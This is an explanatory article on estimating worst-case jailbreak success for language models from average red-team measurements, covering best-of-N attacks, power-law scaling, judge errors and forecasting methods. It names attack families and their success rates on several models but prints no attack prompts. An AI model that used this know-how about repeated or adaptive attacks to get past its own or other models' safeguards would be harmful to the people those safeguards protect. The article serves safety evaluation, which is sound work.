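# Estimating worst-case attack success from average-case red-team samples

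## What a red-team average measures and what an attacker experiences

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system on purpose to find out how it fails. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, much of this work concerns jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Red teamers traditionally collected examples of failure, and many still do, but increasingly they also report an attack success rate (ASR). This is an average over a list of requests, often with a single attempt at each. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe how researchers use the ASR to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a safeguard works. Someone attacking a deployed model can keep trying, and can also switch to attacks that the testers never used. Statistical methods are much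 better suited to estimating the effect of repeated attempts than the effect of switching attacks.

### How a test produces a number

A test starts from a list of requests, the harmful goals an attacker might want the model to help with. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) break each attempt into three steps. An attacker, human or automated, turns the request into a query, the exact text sent to the model. The model generates a response. A judge (a person or a classifier) reads the response and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

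Chance can enter at every step. Automated attacks usually pick at random among many phrasings of a request, and the random process that produces the queries is the attack distribution. Models also sample their responses, so the same query can draw a refusal now and a harmful answer a minute later. Even an automated judge can waver. Feng and colleagues treat an attempt as one independent run of the whole pipeline, which gives every request a per-request success probability p, the chance that one attempt at it succeeds. For a benchmark of K requests with probabilities p₁ to p_K, the expected share that fall to a single attempt is their mean:

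ASR@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K

A best-of-N attack makes N attempts at a request and needs only one success. All N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

ASR@N = the average, over the K requests, of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because the figure counts the goals an attacker reached, not the attacks that worked. Anyone can therefore raise it by allowing more attempts per goal. In one published comparison they examine, a new method scored 89% and an established rival scored 31% on the same model. The new method got credit for a request if the best of 392 responses passed the judge, while the rival got only one response per request. If each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.01, at least one of 392 attempts succeeds about 98% of the time, so the two percentages measure different things.

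The per-query success probability q is the chance that one exact text draws a harmful response, and p is the average of q over the queries that the attack distribution produces for a request. The two can differ greatly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, none of them designed as an attack, and estimated q for each. For one request to Phi-4, an open-weight model, q was just under one in a million for the original wording and 0.19 for the most dangerous rewording. Getting a harmful response would take about a million attempts on average with the original and about five with that rewording. An attack that picked uniformly at random among the 25 rewordings would have a p of at least 0.0076, even if the other 24 never succeeded.

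The measured success rate depends on the judge as much as on the attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored them in several ways. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded on 96.0% of requests when the judge only checked that the response contained no refusal phrases. The rate was 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

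### Three meanings of "worst case"

People who complain that an average understates the worst case can mean quite different things by it.

An attacker may make N attempts at one request, all drawn from the same attack distribution. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.01, Nguyen and colleagues calculate a chance of about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. This increase comes entirely from repeating the attack, since the success rate per attempt stays at 1%.

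They may also mean the most dangerous query in a much larger sample. A developer evaluates m queries before release, and users then send M, which may run to billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines worst-query risk as the largest q among those M queries. If F(t) is the share of queries in the distribution with q no higher than t, the chance that at least one of M independent queries has q above t is 1 − F(t)^M. If one query in 10,000 has q above one half, a test of 100 queries has about a 1% chance of including such a query, but a deployment of 100,000 will almost certainly include at least one. A properly run test can therefore show nothing alarming even though some user will break the model after release.

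Security researchers usually use "worst case" in a stronger sense, to mean the best query that any attacker could find. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a worst-case evaluation should measure how well a defence holds up against the strongest possible attacker, one who adapts to its design and has no artificial limit on computing. Cryptographers define security similarly, by considering every possible attacker within some limit on computation.

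The quantities for repeated attempts and larger samples each have a definite value once the attack distribution, model and judge are specified, and more data brings an estimate closer to that value. The best query that any attacker could find is instead a maximum over all possible texts, which isn't defined relative to any distribution. A million failed draws from one attack distribution show that dangerous queries are rare under that distribution, but they don't show whether there is a text with q close to 1 that the distribution almost never produces, or how hard that text would be to find with a different search method.

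The strongest attacker is not the right benchmark for every purpose. Jones and colleagues note that a search for the worst query can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by searching in the wrong place. The larger sample is probably the better guide for a developer worried about failures that ordinary users will run into.

### Systems with the same average

ASR@1 does not determine how much risk a patient attacker poses, even if the attacker never changes method. Here are three hypothetical systems, each with an ASR@1 of 1%.

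| System | How p varies across requests | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | every request has p = 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Split | half have p = 0.02, half have p = 0 | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| Concentrated | 1% always succeed, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An attacker with a hundred attempts succeeds on most requests against the uniform system. Extra attempts don't help against the concentrated system, because the vulnerable requests work on the first attempt and the others never work.

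A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish these systems, however many requests it includes. If the testers draw requests at random from a large pool, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 on all three systems, so the results follow the same distribution. A second attempt at the same request can distinguish them. Among requests that succeed once, 1% succeed again on the uniform system, 2% on the split system and 100% on the concentrated one.

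Something close to this happens with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues took two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model, and sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 sampling settings. ASR@1 stayed near 20% under almost all of the settings, but ASR@49 rose with temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At higher temperatures many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of them moved from a p of practically zero to a p slightly above it, and those small probabilities add up over 49 attempts. The spread of p across requests determines how aggregate success grows with repeated attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works out this relation for repeated sampling on benchmark problems.

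The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two systems. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure that counts a request only if every attempt succeeds. With 100 attempts, the concentrated system still scores 1% and the uniform system scores practically zero, so the uniform system, which looks far worse under ASR@100, now looks better. The stricter measure is useful for judging how reliable an attack is, but it matters little to an attacker who needs only one harmful answer.

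Judge errors can also make a model look like the uniform system, because an error rate that hardly matters for single attempts can dominate the result of a best-of-N test. If a model never produces a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, independently each time, the test will record an ASR@1 of 1% and an ASR@100 of 63%, both entirely due to judge error. Nguyen and colleagues give 39.5% for 50 attempts.

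### A ceiling on ASR@N

The average does set a limit, at least for independent attempts. Write f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^N for the chance that N attempts at one request succeed at least once. Its slope is N(1 − p)^(N−1), which shrinks as p grows: going from p = 0 to p = 0.01 helps a persistent attacker a lot, and going from 0.50 to 0.51 hardly at all. The second derivative, −N(N − 1)(1 − p)^(N−2), is never positive, so f is concave. Jensen's inequality, a standard result that *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) sets out, says that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. Averaging over requests therefore gives

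ASR@N ≤ 1 − (1 − mean p)^N

For N above 1, the two sides are equal only when every request has the same p, as on the uniform system. ASR@N is never below ASR@1, because f(p) is never below p, and on the concentrated system the two are equal. An ASR@1 of 1% is therefore compatible with any ASR@100 between 1% and 63%.

This formula uses the true mean, which testers do not know. If the true mean is 1% and testers try 159 requests (the number Feng and colleagues used) once each, they will record no successes about one time in five. Putting that zero into the formula would give a ceiling of zero.

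The ceiling is also the exact success probability for an attacker who picks a new random request for each attempt. Feng and colleagues show that N such attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − mean p)^N. On the concentrated system, this attacker has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts, even though ASR@100 is 1%, because at least one attempt is likely to hit a vulnerable request. A company that wants to know whether any harmful response will get out should look at this probability rather than at ASR@N.

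The chance that at least one attempt succeeds depends on whether the attempts are independent. Imagine an attack with 100 variants, exactly one of which always works. Picking variants at random, with repeats allowed, gives p = 0.01 and a 63% chance of success in 100 attempts, but trying each variant once is certain to succeed. The union bound, from the same textbook, still holds in that case: the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. ASR@N is therefore at most N times ASR@1, provided that each attempt, taken alone, has the same chance of success as in the test. With 100 attempts at 1%, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. Near-duplicate attempts tend to succeed less often overall than independent ones would, since when one fails the others probably fail as well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns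 that near-duplicates, independent variations and adaptive attacks each produce a different curve.

The ceiling limits the average over requests, but an attacker with a specific goal faces the p of that goal. On the concentrated system, the ceiling for one attempt is 1%, yet an attacker who wants one of the vulnerable requests succeeds every time. The average only limits how many such requests there can be. With a mean of 1%, at most 2% of requests can have a p of one half or more. A low average is little reassurance if those include the most dangerous requests on the list.

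The ceiling also doesn't carry over to a new attack. Each p depends on the attack distribution, model and judge, so a different attack has a new set of p values with a new mean. Feng and colleagues likewise treat the distributions they fit as properties of the chosen requests and pipeline. Success rates can vary even within a single family of attacks. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) vary only the settings of one attack and call a single ASR incomplete without information about how the other variants did.

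So it matters a great deal whether an attacker is merely persistent or also adaptive. A persistent attacker draws more attempts from the same attack distribution, which increases N but leaves p unchanged. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence or to earlier results, which changes p. An attacker who resends a query because it worked is adaptive, since that query probably has a higher q than the average one, but an attacker who only stops at the first success is not. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to non-adaptive adversaries and acknowledge that real ones may adjust their queries to the model. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar caution about the formula for repeated attempts.

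With p = 0.0001, a persistent attacker needs about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of success, while an adaptive attacker who has found a query with q = 0.5 needs one. The failures recorded in the original test give no estimate of how long finding that query would take.

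## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

When an attacker keeps drawing from one attack distribution, success usually climbs steeply over the first hundred or so attempts per request and then more and more slowly. Several groups have measured this on real models and mostly attribute the slow growth to the requests with the smallest p. They disagree about how the curve continues once all but a few requests have had a successful attempt.

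### Measured success rates

The best-known measurements come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and attacked with up to 10,000 copies of each request, randomly altered by superficial changes to the lettering. The attack used no feedback from earlier failures, so every attempt was a fresh draw from the same distribution. The researchers also read every response that their automated judge flagged as a success.

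Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording. Using altered copies of each request, the attack succeeded on 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. At 10,000 attempts, the rate was 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of the requests that eventually drew a harmful answer, more than half did so within the first 100 attempts on the Claude and GPT models, compared with only 22% to 30% on the Gemini models.

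Much of this success depended on altering the text. Hughes and colleagues also sent the original wording 500 times, and on the three models they highlight, the success rate with 500 altered copies was 3.5 to 22 times as high. They resent the altered texts that had worked, 100 times each, and got a harmful response about 30% of the time on average. If all altered copies of a request were equally likely to succeed, a copy that had worked once would succeed no more often than a new one. Many of these requests had needed more than 100 attempts before one succeeded, so a repeat rate of 30% means that q varies a great deal from copy to copy.

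This variation makes repeats less useful than fresh copies. If an attacker draws M responses to one random copy, the chance that all M fail is the average of (1 − q)^M over the copies. By Jensen's inequality, that average is at least (1 − p)^M, the chance that M fresh copies all fail. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) derives this inequality and shows that the gap widens with the variance of q.

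Repeating the exact same prompt can still raise attack success a lot. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful queries, without using any jailbreak. They compared these with a single response to each query under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. The table gives the share of queries that drew at least one harmful response.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
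|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The increase from 1.6% to 74.0% between the two columns combines the effect of switching from greedy decoding to random sampling with the effect of sampling repeatedly. Greedy decoding removes the randomness from the response, so a query with a q of 0.3 under ordinary sampling may well draw a refusal every time under greedy decoding.

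Judge errors add up over repeated attempts. At this scale, wrongly flagging even one in every 10,000 refusals could by itself make about 63% of queries appear to break. On Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged no responses for 82% of the queries, so its error rate on that model's refusals must usually be far lower. This is some reassurance about the other models too, but the judge's error rate may differ between models.

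Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller version of the same experiment, which shows how much the choice of judge can affect the measured success rate. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2-7B. None succeeded with one response per request. With 100 responses per request, half succeeded according to a language-model judge, and all succeeded according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases. Some of the responses without refusal phrases were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

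### Why the average falls more slowly than any single request

Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed a power law, a relation in which one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a · N^(−b)

When ASR@N is close to 1, −log(ASR@N) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests for which all N attempts failed. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in N then multiplies this share by the same factor, 10^(−b). The exponent b was similar for many of the models, while a varied considerably.

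This is puzzling, because the probability that every attempt fails drops much faster than a power law for any single request. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. For p = 0.01, that is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000, a drop by a factor of more than 8,000. A power law with b = 0.4 drops by a factor of 2.5 over the same range. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* confirms, using the data of Hughes and colleagues and results from language models solving mathematics problems, that failure falls exponentially on individual items while the average roughly follows a power law.

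The explanation lies in averaging over requests with different values of p. Write E for that average and f(p) for the density of p across requests. Since ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N,

1 − ASR@N = E[(1 − p)^N] = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

For large N the factor (1 − p)^N is practically zero unless p is very small, so only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that f(p) is close to C · p^(b−1) there, for some positive constants C and b. Replacing (1 − p)^N with e^(−Np) and substituting u = Np gives

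1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C · Γ(b) · N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. A mixture of exponentials has become a power law.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves two theorems about this relationship. If the density near zero is C · p^(b−1) plus a comparatively small correction, then −log(ASR@N) approaches C · Γ(b) · N^(−b) as N grows. Conversely, under mild regularity conditions, if −log(ASR@N) approaches A · N^(−b), then the density near zero must approach (A/Γ(b)) · p^(b−1). So a power law in the number of attempts implies a power law in the density of very hard requests, and vice versa, and b determines both exponents.

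After N attempts, almost all requests with p well above 1/N have been broken, and almost all with p well below 1/N remain unbroken. The unbroken share should therefore be close to the share of requests with p below 1/N. Integrating the density from 0 to 1/N shows that this second share is (C/b) · N^(−b), and the unbroken share is Γ(b + 1) times that. For b between 0 and 1, this factor lies between 0.89 and 1, so the two shares are nearly equal. A curve measured up to N = 100 mostly reflects how many requests have p above or below 0.01, while its continuation to N = 10,000 depends on how the remaining requests are distributed over much smaller values of p.

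Both theorems assume that p has a smooth density down to zero. If a share s of the requests has a p of exactly zero, ASR@N levels off at 1 − s instead of approaching 100%. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack may eventually break any request, though they say larger tests would have to confirm this. But 10,000 failures in a row can barely distinguish a request with p = 0 from one with p = 0.000001, which would produce the same result 99% of the time.

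The spread in p seems to come partly from the requests as well as the model under attack. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts each one took and found that the rank correlations between models were typically 0.6 to 0.8. Correlations with a model that had a specialised defence called circuit breaking were only 0.3 to 0.5. A benchmark with more requests that most models guard against well would probably give a different exponent, even for the same model and attack.

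### A worked example

Feng and colleagues assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with density proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1). Its mean is α/(α + β), and its shape near zero makes α the exponent of the power law. The failure probability also has an exact formula:

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + N))

For large N this is close to (Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)) · N^(−α). The exact formula can also be written as a product of N fractions, β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … , with one fraction for each failed attempt.

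Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. If it fails, the chance that the next attempt on the same request succeeds is 0.4/5.4, or 7.4%. After 100 failures it is 0.4/104.4, about 0.4%, and after 1,000 failures about 0.04%. Each request keeps the same p throughout, but the chance of success drops because a long run of failures is evidence that the request is one of the hard ones.

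Multiplying the fractions gives the second row of this table. The first row is for the case where every request has the same mean p, and the third is for a different Beta distribution.

| Distribution of p | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every request has p = 0.091 | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Beta(0.4, 4) | 9% | 41% | 74% | 89% | 96% |
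| Beta(0.2, 1) | 17% | 43% | 63% | 77% | 85% |

Under Beta(0.4, 4), about 12% of requests have a p below 0.001, and about 11% are still unbroken after 1,000 attempts, as expected from the 1/N approximation. Each further tenfold increase in N leaves about 40% of the remaining requests unbroken. An attacker would need about 6,600 attempts per request to break 95% of requests and about 370,000 to break 99%.

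Attack success grows faster at large N when α is larger. Feng and colleagues state the opposite in a passage on how many attempts are needed to reach a target success rate, but their formula raises a ratio greater than one to the power 1/α, so a smaller α increases the number of attempts needed.

### When rankings reverse

Beta(0.2, 1) starts with nearly twice the success rate of Beta(0.4, 4) but ends with a much lower one. The two curves cross at about 14 attempts. If these were two attacks on the same model, an evaluator who tried each request only once would misjudge which attack is more dangerous when used persistently.

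Feng and colleagues observed almost exactly this on GPT-4.1-mini. They compared random text alterations, the attack from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write additions to a request that make a harmful answer more likely. ADV-LLM had the higher ASR@1, but the random alterations had overtaken it by N = 15. Between 200 and 1,000 attempts, the share of requests on which the attack had not yet succeeded fell from 33% to 25% for ADV-LLM and from 17% to 7% for the random alterations, which corresponds to exponents of about 0.2 and 0.5. Apparently, ADV-LLM works well on many requests and hardly at all on a substantial minority, while random alterations have a small chance of working on almost every request.

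The ranking of models can also change with the number of attempts. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied at 1.6% under greedy decoding. With repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond 1,000 samples per query it gave them to more. By 10,000 samples, it had done so for about 32 more of the 313 queries. Which of the two is safer therefore depends on how many times the attacker tries, at least for plain queries and this judge.

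Unequal budgets can also reverse which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model. One repeatedly rewrites the request, and the other sets it in a fictional scene. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points, but it could draw up to 25 responses per request, while the fictional-scene attack could draw only one. When both were limited to five responses per request, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole difference, and the comparison covers only 50 requests. The reversal on GPT-4.1-mini is more informative, because both attacks had the same number of attempts at every point on the curve.

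### Three accounts of the curve at large N

The Beta distribution is convenient, but no theory of language models requires it. Two other proposals make different assumptions about the hardest requests and predict different curves.

| Account | Assumption about very small p | Unbroken share at large N |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | density close to p^(α−1) all the way to zero | proportional to N^(−α) |
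| Halder and colleagues | no request has p below some floor p₀ | proportional to N^(−ν) · (1 − p₀)^N |
| Biroli | log p follows a normal distribution | falls faster than any power law but slower than an exponential |

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) assumes that p has a lower limit p₀ across prompts, and that the share of prompts with p close to p₀ follows a power law with exponent ν. The paper proves that these assumptions lead to the form in the table. If p₀ is zero, some prompts come arbitrarily close to perfect safety and the result is an ordinary power law. If p₀ is positive, the exponential factor eventually dominates. With p₀ = 0.001, that factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and less than 0.0001 after 10,000, so the curve can look like a power law over many attempts before it bends.

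In their experiments, repeated sampling of plain harmful prompts gave roughly a power law. When they added text optimised to weaken the model's refusals, success often grew exponentially. The abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports the same general pattern in models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. How far the curve departs from a power law also depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. Under attack, the curve for a model that Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law, while the curve for Llama-3.2-3B departed from it substantially.

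One proposed explanation for the two regimes uses a model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which possible responses form clusters and some clusters are unsafe. A weak push toward the unsafe clusters leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, but a strong push gives even the safest prompt some chance of an unsafe response, which creates the floor. The mathematics applies to a toy language with two symbols, so it shows that the mechanism is coherent but not that real models work this way.

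Biroli also starts from physics but derives a different distribution for p, the log-normal. In this model, a harmful response has to cross a barrier whose height is −log p, averaged over the variations of a request, and barrier heights are approximately normally distributed across requests. There is no floor on p, but very small values are rarer than under any power law.

A pure power law and Biroli's law differ in their local exponent, which is the slope of the curve at a given N when both axes are logarithmic. This exponent measures how fast the unbroken share is shrinking. It is constant for a pure power law but keeps rising for Biroli's law, eventually in proportion to the logarithm of N.

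Biroli tested this on 400 requests from AdvBench, another public collection, using 10,000 random variations of each. The local exponents below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a judge released alongside HarmBench.

| Number of attempts N | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Log-normal law | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

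The unbroken share fell by a factor of nearly six between 30 and 3,000 attempts, based on interpolation between the measured values. Under a power law with the exponent measured at N = 30, it would have fallen by a factor of less than two.

These figures are strong evidence against a single fixed exponent over the whole range, but weaker evidence against a Beta distribution. A Beta law only becomes a power law when N is large compared with β. Before that, its local exponent is approximately αN/(N + β), which also rises with N. For Beta(0.4, 4), the rise is almost over by N = 100, but with a β of several hundred it would still be noticeable at N = 1,000. A rising exponent alone therefore can't distinguish a Beta law from a log-normal law. Biroli compared the two laws' predictions on two models, using only the first 100 attempts for fitting, and the log-normal law came closer to the results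 at up to 10,000 attempts. The log-normal law probably describes these data better, though one author's comparison on two related models is limited evidence.

### The hardest request in a finite dataset

Biroli also has an alternative explanation for the exponential regime that Halder and colleagues report. Every benchmark has a finite number of requests, K, so the measured unbroken share is an average of K exponentials:

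1 − ASR@N = ((1 − p₁)^N + (1 − p₂)^N + … + (1 − p_K)^N) / K

As N grows, the terms for the easier requests shrink fastest. Eventually almost all of the remaining sum comes from the request with the smallest p, p_min, and the curve becomes approximately (1 − p_min)^N / K. This is a pure exponential, whatever distribution the requests came from. Biroli puts the change at around N = 1/p_min.

The mathematics is certainly right, and it fits an earlier anomaly. In the text experiments of Hughes and colleagues, success on Llama 3 8B grew faster than any power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* attributes this to the attack having broken all 159 requests within the available attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the growth in average success.

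The number of attempts at which the curve becomes exponential depends heavily on how widely p varies. With 159 requests drawn from Beta(0.4, 4), the hardest would typically have a p of about one in 1.6 million, so no practical test would reach the exponential regime. In Biroli's data for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, p varies much less. With Granite Guardian as the judge, log p has a mean of −3.07 and a standard deviation of 0.55. The hardest of 400 draws from a normal distribution typically lies about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, which gives a log p of −4.6 and a p of about 0.01. The curve should then leave the log-normal law at around 100 attempts, and Biroli measured 111. Beyond that point the local exponent rose from about 2 to about 100, as expected for an exponential, whose local exponent is roughly p_min · N.

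Changing the number of requests is a more direct test. Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and found that each followed the log-normal law until its hardest request dominated the result, and that the bend came later in larger subsets. If the bend reflected a floor shared by all requests, it would settle at around 1/p₀ attempts once the subsets were large enough. The bend was still moving at 400 requests, so dataset size is the likelier cause in these data. However, a floor slightly below the smallest p in the set would produce the same pattern, and only a larger collection of requests could rule that out.

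Where the bend appears also depends on the judge. In a blind check of 500 responses, Biroli found that only 14% of the responses Granite Guardian flagged on this model were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 checked responses that only Granite Guardian had flagged were harmful. The bend near 100 attempts therefore mostly reflects how often Granite Guardian mistakes a safe response to those requests for a harmful one (about 1.4% of responses, by Biroli's estimate), and it is weak evidence of how hard the requests are to break. With the HarmBench judge, the bend had not appeared by 10,000 attempts, and the fitted law predicts it near 20,000.

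Judge errors could also create the floor that Halder and colleagues assume. If a judge wrongly flags a fraction ε of all safe responses, no request has a measured p below ε, and the measured unbroken share falls at least as fast as (1 − ε)^N. An exponential regime in published data could come from a model with some chance of failing on every request, from a short list of requests, or from a judge with a constant error rate, because all three give the same formula.

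The height of the curve helps check whether a short list of requests explains an exponential drop in the unbroken share. One request out of 400 contributes at most 0.25 percentage points to that share, so it cannot account for more than half of it until ASR@N passes 99.5%. For a list of 100 requests, the threshold is 98%. An exponential drop that starts while a tenth of the requests are still unbroken needs another explanation.

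Comparing GPT-Turbo-4.5 with Llama-3.2-3B does not help to choose between the explanations. An attack that works better on the weaker model also raises p for that model's hardest request, so the bend would come earlier whether it reflects a real floor or a finite dataset. Biroli did not repeat the optimised attacks that produced the exponential regime, and says that the barrier model, which assumes independent random variations, does not describe such attacks. A finite dataset is therefore a plausible explanation for the published result, but the evidence is indirect, and Biroli claims only that the two are consistent.

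All of Biroli's evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of it from an attack that adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which requires access to the model's weights. The log-normal shape also held for random changes to the letters, in a smaller test on one model. The 2024 data contain a hint about larger models, as the curve for GPT-4o bent slightly toward faster growth than a power law. At 89% success, more than a dozen of the 159 requests had still not succeeded, too many for a single hard request to explain the bend.

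## Forecasting large attack budgets from a few attempts

Measuring ASR@10,000 directly takes 10,000 attempts at every request, or 1.59 million for a benchmark of 159 requests. Testers usually make far fewer attempts per request (n, often 100 or fewer) and forecast ASR@N for a larger N. Estimators differ mainly in how they treat requests on which all n attempts failed.

### Counting subsets of the measured attempts

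When N is no larger than n, the data already contain the answer. Suppose that k of the n attempts at a request succeeded, and pick N of the n at random. The chance that the selection contains no success is the number of ways to choose N attempts from the n − k failures, divided by the number of ways to choose N from all n. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimate for one request is

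1 − C(n − k, N) / C(n, N)

and the average over requests estimates ASR@N. With 3 successes in 100 attempts, for example, it gives 27% for N = 10. The estimator comes from research on code generation and is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the estimator becomes less precise as the attack budget N approaches the number of measured attempts n. For a request with a per-attempt success probability of p = 0.01 and 100 measured attempts, the paper's formulas give a standard deviation of 0.01 for N = 1 and 0.48 for N = 100. Averaging over 159 such requests reduces the standard deviation for N = 100 to about 0.04. The estimator doesn't exist for N above n, since 1,000 attempts can't be chosen from a record of 100.

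### Plugging in the observed rates

The simplest way past that limit is to treat k/n as the true p of each request:

ASR@N ≈ the average, over requests, of 1 − (1 − k/n)^N

Substituting the observed success rate k/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N treats every request without a success as perfectly safe. But a request with p = 0.001 yields no successes in 100 attempts about 90% of the time, and 1,000 attempts would yield at least one with probability 63%. Because the formula is concave in p, random error in k/n also lowers the estimate on average.

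The bias is severe when N is much larger than n. If a request has one success in 100 attempts, the plug-in estimate of its chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.99^1000, which is over 99.99%. If it has no successes, the estimate is zero. The forecast ASR@1000 is therefore almost exactly the ASR@100 that the testers have already measured. If p follows the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, the plug-in forecast is about 74%, while the true ASR@1000 is 89%.

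### Fitting a straight line on log axes

Another method uses the power law that Hughes and colleagues observed. If −log(ASR@N) is close to a · N^(−b), then log(−log(ASR@N)) falls roughly linearly with log N. Testers can estimate ASR@1 up to ASR@n by counting subsets, fit a line to the transformed estimates by least squares, and extend it to larger N.

Kazdan and colleagues give four reasons to distrust such regressions. The first two concern ordinary least squares, which works best when the points have independent errors of equal size. First, the errors are not independent, because all the points come from the same attempts. For a single request, k determines the estimate for every N, so a hundred points contain much less information than they seem to. Second, the precision of the points varies with N. Third, the true curve may not be a power law. Fourth, even if it eventually becomes one,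 it may do so only at values of N that the test never reached.

A made-up example shows how much the last problem can matter. Suppose the unbroken share is 0.9 · N^(−0.8) + 0.1 · N^(−0.1). It falls from 100% at N = 1 to 22% at N = 10, and a power law through those two points predicts 1% at N = 1,000. The true value is 5%, because by then the slowly shrinking second term makes up almost all the sum.

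Kazdan and colleagues tested regression on the jailbreak data of Hughes and colleagues and on mathematics and programming problems, where it often predicted success rates above 100%. This happened partly because they fitted a straight line to log(ASR@N), so the predicted rate passes 100% if the line keeps rising. The version with two logarithms can't predict rates above 100%. Their four objections apply to both versions, but the errors are probably a different size in the version with two logarithms.

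### Fitting the distribution of p

A better method is to estimate how p varies across requests and then calculate ASR@N from that distribution. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* sorts the observed rates into bins and fits a distribution to the number of requests in each bin. Requests with no successes go into the lowest bin, which covers every p too small for the test to resolve. On simulated data, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the relative error of least squares.

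Kazdan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later found that the binning puts too much weight on very hard requests, so that forecasts for large N come out too low. They fit the success counts directly instead, as do Feng and colleagues. If p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, the probability of k successes in n attempts is

P(k) = C(n, k) · B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B(a, b) = Γ(a) · Γ(b) / Γ(a + b). This is the beta-binomial distribution. A numerical search finds the α and β that maximise the product of P(k) over all requests, and the exact formula for ASR@N under a Beta distribution then gives the forecast.

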